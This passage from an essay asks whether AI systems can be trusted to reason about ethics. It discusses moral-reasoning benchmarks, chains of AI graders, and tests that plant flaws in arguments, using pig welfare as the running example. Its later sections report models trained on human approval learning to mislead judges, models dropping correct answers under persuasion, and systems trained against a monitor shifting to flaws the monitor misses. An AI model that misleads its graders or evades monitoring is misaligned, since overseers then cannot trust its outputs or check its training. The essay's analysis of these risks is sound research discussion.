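One reader of the essay in Forethought's newsletter said that developers who know how ethics differs from the checkable subjects can adjust for the differences through careful argument. For example, simple theories often predict well in physics, but developers might decide that a preference for simplicity is less reliable in ethics. Another reader proposed also testing the systems on uncheckable questions where people are already confident of the answer. The first reader thought this was better but still incomplete,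 because people would need a way to decide which answers to label correct. That reader would also ask whether the systems' rules seem plausible in themselves.

These additions are sensible, but they bring back the human judgment that the contest was supposed to replace. The cases people are confident about may also be too easy. Any system trained on modern writing will condemn slavery, including one that would have defended it if trained on the writing of 1700.

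Another reader thought ethics was no different from other subjects where people extend tested ideas to things they can't observe. Physicists are confident that stars still exist after they move too far away for their light to reach us. Well-tested physical laws give our position no special role, so physicists have reason to treat the stars we can see as a good guide to those we can't. Shulman's plan needs a similar reason for thinking that rules that predict pork prices also give the right weight to a pig's suffering.

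### Does skill carry over?

The value of the contest depends on how closely skill on checkable questions correlates with skill in ethics. Suppose there are 20 systems and both skills follow a bell curve. The winner will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on checkable questions. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.8, the winner's expected skill in ethics is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.2, it is only 0.4.

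Nobody can measure the correlation with being right about ethics, but researchers have measured a correlation with moral reasoning graded on experts' criteria. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require a system to notice an affected person or explain a trade-off. A language model then checked which criteria each system's reasoning met. The table gives the percentage of criteria met.

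| Model | Identifying what matters | Weighing it logically | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 47.9 | 81.1 |

The models' overall scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics, programming, general knowledge or user preference (−0.245 to 0.216). This seems to count against Shulman's plan, but 14 models are too few to be sure. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The scoring also favours systems that write out more of their reasoning, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. That may be why the smallest model did best in three of the five model families.

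*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that skill carries over. The researchers collected 951 critiques of short arguments, many of them philosophical, and experts rated how good each critique was. They argue that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. They compared models' rankings of the critiques with those of their main expert. GPT-5 had a weighted error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings, and models that were more capable in general tended to do better.

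However, the "thinking" modes that had greatly improved models' mathematics hardly helped. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it did not generalise. If so, general ability carries over to philosophy better than extra practice on checkable problems does. These were 2025 models, so later ones may differ.

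Epoch AI, a research group, reports newer models' results on a benchmark with the same kind of expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree with one another, and the benchmark's developers estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85.

Even a perfect score on such tests would show that a system reasons well, not that a bridge premise is true. *MoReBench* confirmed that its criteria do not favour one side. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the two sets received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. One system could therefore earn top marks for defending stalls and another for condemning them. Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Index also separates ability from opinion. It includes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study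 of rational choice, but leaves out another 130 that measure a model's attitudes.

### A ladder of graders

Philosophers could grade AI systems' philosophy directly instead of testing the systems on other subjects. Bentham's Bulldog calls one version the escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AI systems, and developers use the grades to produce systems slightly better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders are supposed to reward skill rather than agreement with their own conclusions.

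This works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing excellent work than to match him. One reader replied that this was not at all obvious. Good work is easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, where a student can follow a proof they could never have found. In philosophy, a reader may admire an argument for its style or reputation, and Parfit's readers already know he is famous.

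Cooper and colleagues give an example of a model failing to recognise bad philosophy. Someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so a critic who objects that it already contains an "ought" is wrong, even though the objection sounds like a standard one. A better objection is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the mistaken objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. As a grader on the ladder, Claude Opus 4 would have rewarded the next generation for making the same mistake.

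Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose the right weight for harm to a pig is 0.3 and the first graders use it, but graders in every generation are slightly more impressed by arguments that treat pigs as a little less important, so each generation's weight is 5% lower than the last. No grader is alarmed by a successor that differs by 5%, but after 12 generations the weight is 0.16, and the system opposes the ban that its first graders would have supported. If each generation's weight instead moved 5% up or down at random, the typical change after 12 generations would be only about 17%, not enough to reverse the decision.

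More capable generations might also correct mistakes they inherit. If each generation removed a fifth of the shortfall it inherited and added five percentage points of its own, the shortfall would never exceed 25%, and the weight would stay above 0.22. So the ladder is safe in this example if correction keeps up with the bias, but the graders can't measure either rate without knowing the right weight.

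Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting the conclusions they have in common. As with separate panels, this would expose random errors but not a shared 5% bias.

### Planting mistakes in moral arguments

An organiser can create known answers in ethics by planting mistakes in arguments. The organiser takes a sound argument about pigs and inserts one flaw, such as a conclusion about all farms drawn from one unusually good farm. Another flaw might be to shift the meaning of "natural", by arguing that because lying down is natural for sows, a sow who can do little else leads a natural life. The organiser shows such arguments to the panel or AI system under test and counts how often it finds the flaw.

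The Swedish experiment that secretly reversed people's moral statements was in effect a test of this kind, and participants missed about half of the reversals. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes a similar test for simulated judges. The researchers had a language model write advocates' answers containing ten types of error, then checked whether the simulated judge's reply identified each one.

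The largest recent test concerns machine-learning research instead of ethics. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published papers and inserted one methodological flaw into a copy of each. The typical change affected only 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version of each of 1,858 experiments. They saw each pair in both orders and scored only if they were right both times, so guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models, scored 77.9%.

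Some of the errors would be particularly serious in ethics. Models preferred flawed designs that were more specific, more openly explained or more conventional. A preference for the conventional could favor close confinement of pigs today, or slavery in 1700. The order of the two designs also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time with each order counted separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

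The models also did worse when they scored each design without seeing the other version. Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring each version separately is closer to real use, since someone reading an argument about pigs has no corrected copy to compare it with.

Tests with planted flaws need a reliable answer key. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training to review some of the pairs. Of 79 pairs that three strong models had all failed, the reviewers confirmed a real and serious flaw in only 52. Across the whole review, they thought the change might be a reasonable alternative in most of the pairs they did not confirm. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore probably mistakes in the key.

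In ethics, an organiser can plant only flaws that both sides recognise, such as bad statistics and shifts of meaning. If an argument gives no weight to the suffering of sows, a critic of pig farming will call that a flaw, but some defenders will call it a correct premise. The test therefore leaves out badly chosen starting premises, which may be the most important mistakes in the dispute.

The organiser must also count false alarms, because a system that objects to everything will catch every planted flaw. If a system objects to 80 of 100 flawed arguments and 30 of 100 sound ones, an objection multiplies the odds that an argument is flawed by 80/30, or about 2.7. If it objected to 75 of the sound ones instead, the odds would rise by a factor of less than 1.1.

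Repeating the test on the same system may add little. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model looked for a flaw planted in each of 24 medical prediction models, three times per model. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers counted 23 successes in 24 cases. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of its type. An organiser should therefore use many different arguments and include subtle mistakes.

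Planted flaws can also reveal bias. Shulman suggests asking how one would judge a case if the interested parties were on opposite political sides. The organiser can put the same statistical error into an argument for pig stalls and an argument against them. If a panel finds the error 90% of the time in the argument for stalls and 60% in the argument against, it is examining the argument for stalls more carefully, regardless of which side is right.

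### When the score becomes the goal

All of these tests become less reliable when developers train a system to pass them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about stories and write short programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

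Later researchers describe serious problems with the experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The original code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that scored the answers during training saw none of the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only one of the settings and did not repeat the study with human judges, but the original result is now weak evidence about ordinary training.

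The critics still accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings are better evidence of this than the flawed experiment, because their customers later found out what they had bought. The experiment was a poor model of reading comprehension because the scoring model lacked the story, which the critics could fix by supplying it. That same flaw may make the experiment a fair model of ethics. People who grade arguments about pigs can get more facts about the sows, but nobody can give them a text that establishes how much the sows' suffering should count.

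Newer research suggests that plausible arguments are especially dangerous in ethics. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models persuasive arguments against their correct answers on a large multiple-choice exam. The models abandoned those answers more often on topics such as moral disputes and professional law than on mathematics. "Correct" here means only that an answer matched the exam's key. Still, a grader that abandons correct answers under pressure would be unreliable, since the systems it grades could learn to apply that pressure.

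### Keeping the monitor out of training

A test can be useful for monitoring a system even if it would be a bad training target. Suppose a system writes 100 flawed arguments, ten for each of ten kinds of flaw, and the test detects eight of the kinds. As a monitor, it catches 80 of the 100 arguments. Then suppose developers train the system until the test finds nothing. The system may have stopped making those eight kinds of mistake, which leaves 20 flawed arguments, or it may have switched to the two kinds that the test misses, which leaves all 100. The test finds no flaws in either case, so the developers can no longer use it to judge whether training worked.

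Developers can avoid some of this by training against six of the detectable kinds of flaw and keeping the other two for monitoring. If the system has learned to reason better in general, the flaws it was never trained to avoid should become rarer too. If they become more common, it has probably learned to evade the test. Developers also need new examples for each round. If a company discards every version that fails the monitor and releases the first one that passes, it is still selecting for versions that pass, though more slowly.

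Some mistakes are in neither set because people can't agree to plant them. Suppose a company rewards its system both for avoiding planted flaws and for earning the approval of clients who like cheap pork. The system can please these clients by lowering the weight it gives to pigs. Its arguments may contain no bad statistics or shifts of meaning, so the monitor will find nothing wrong even if that weight falls to zero.
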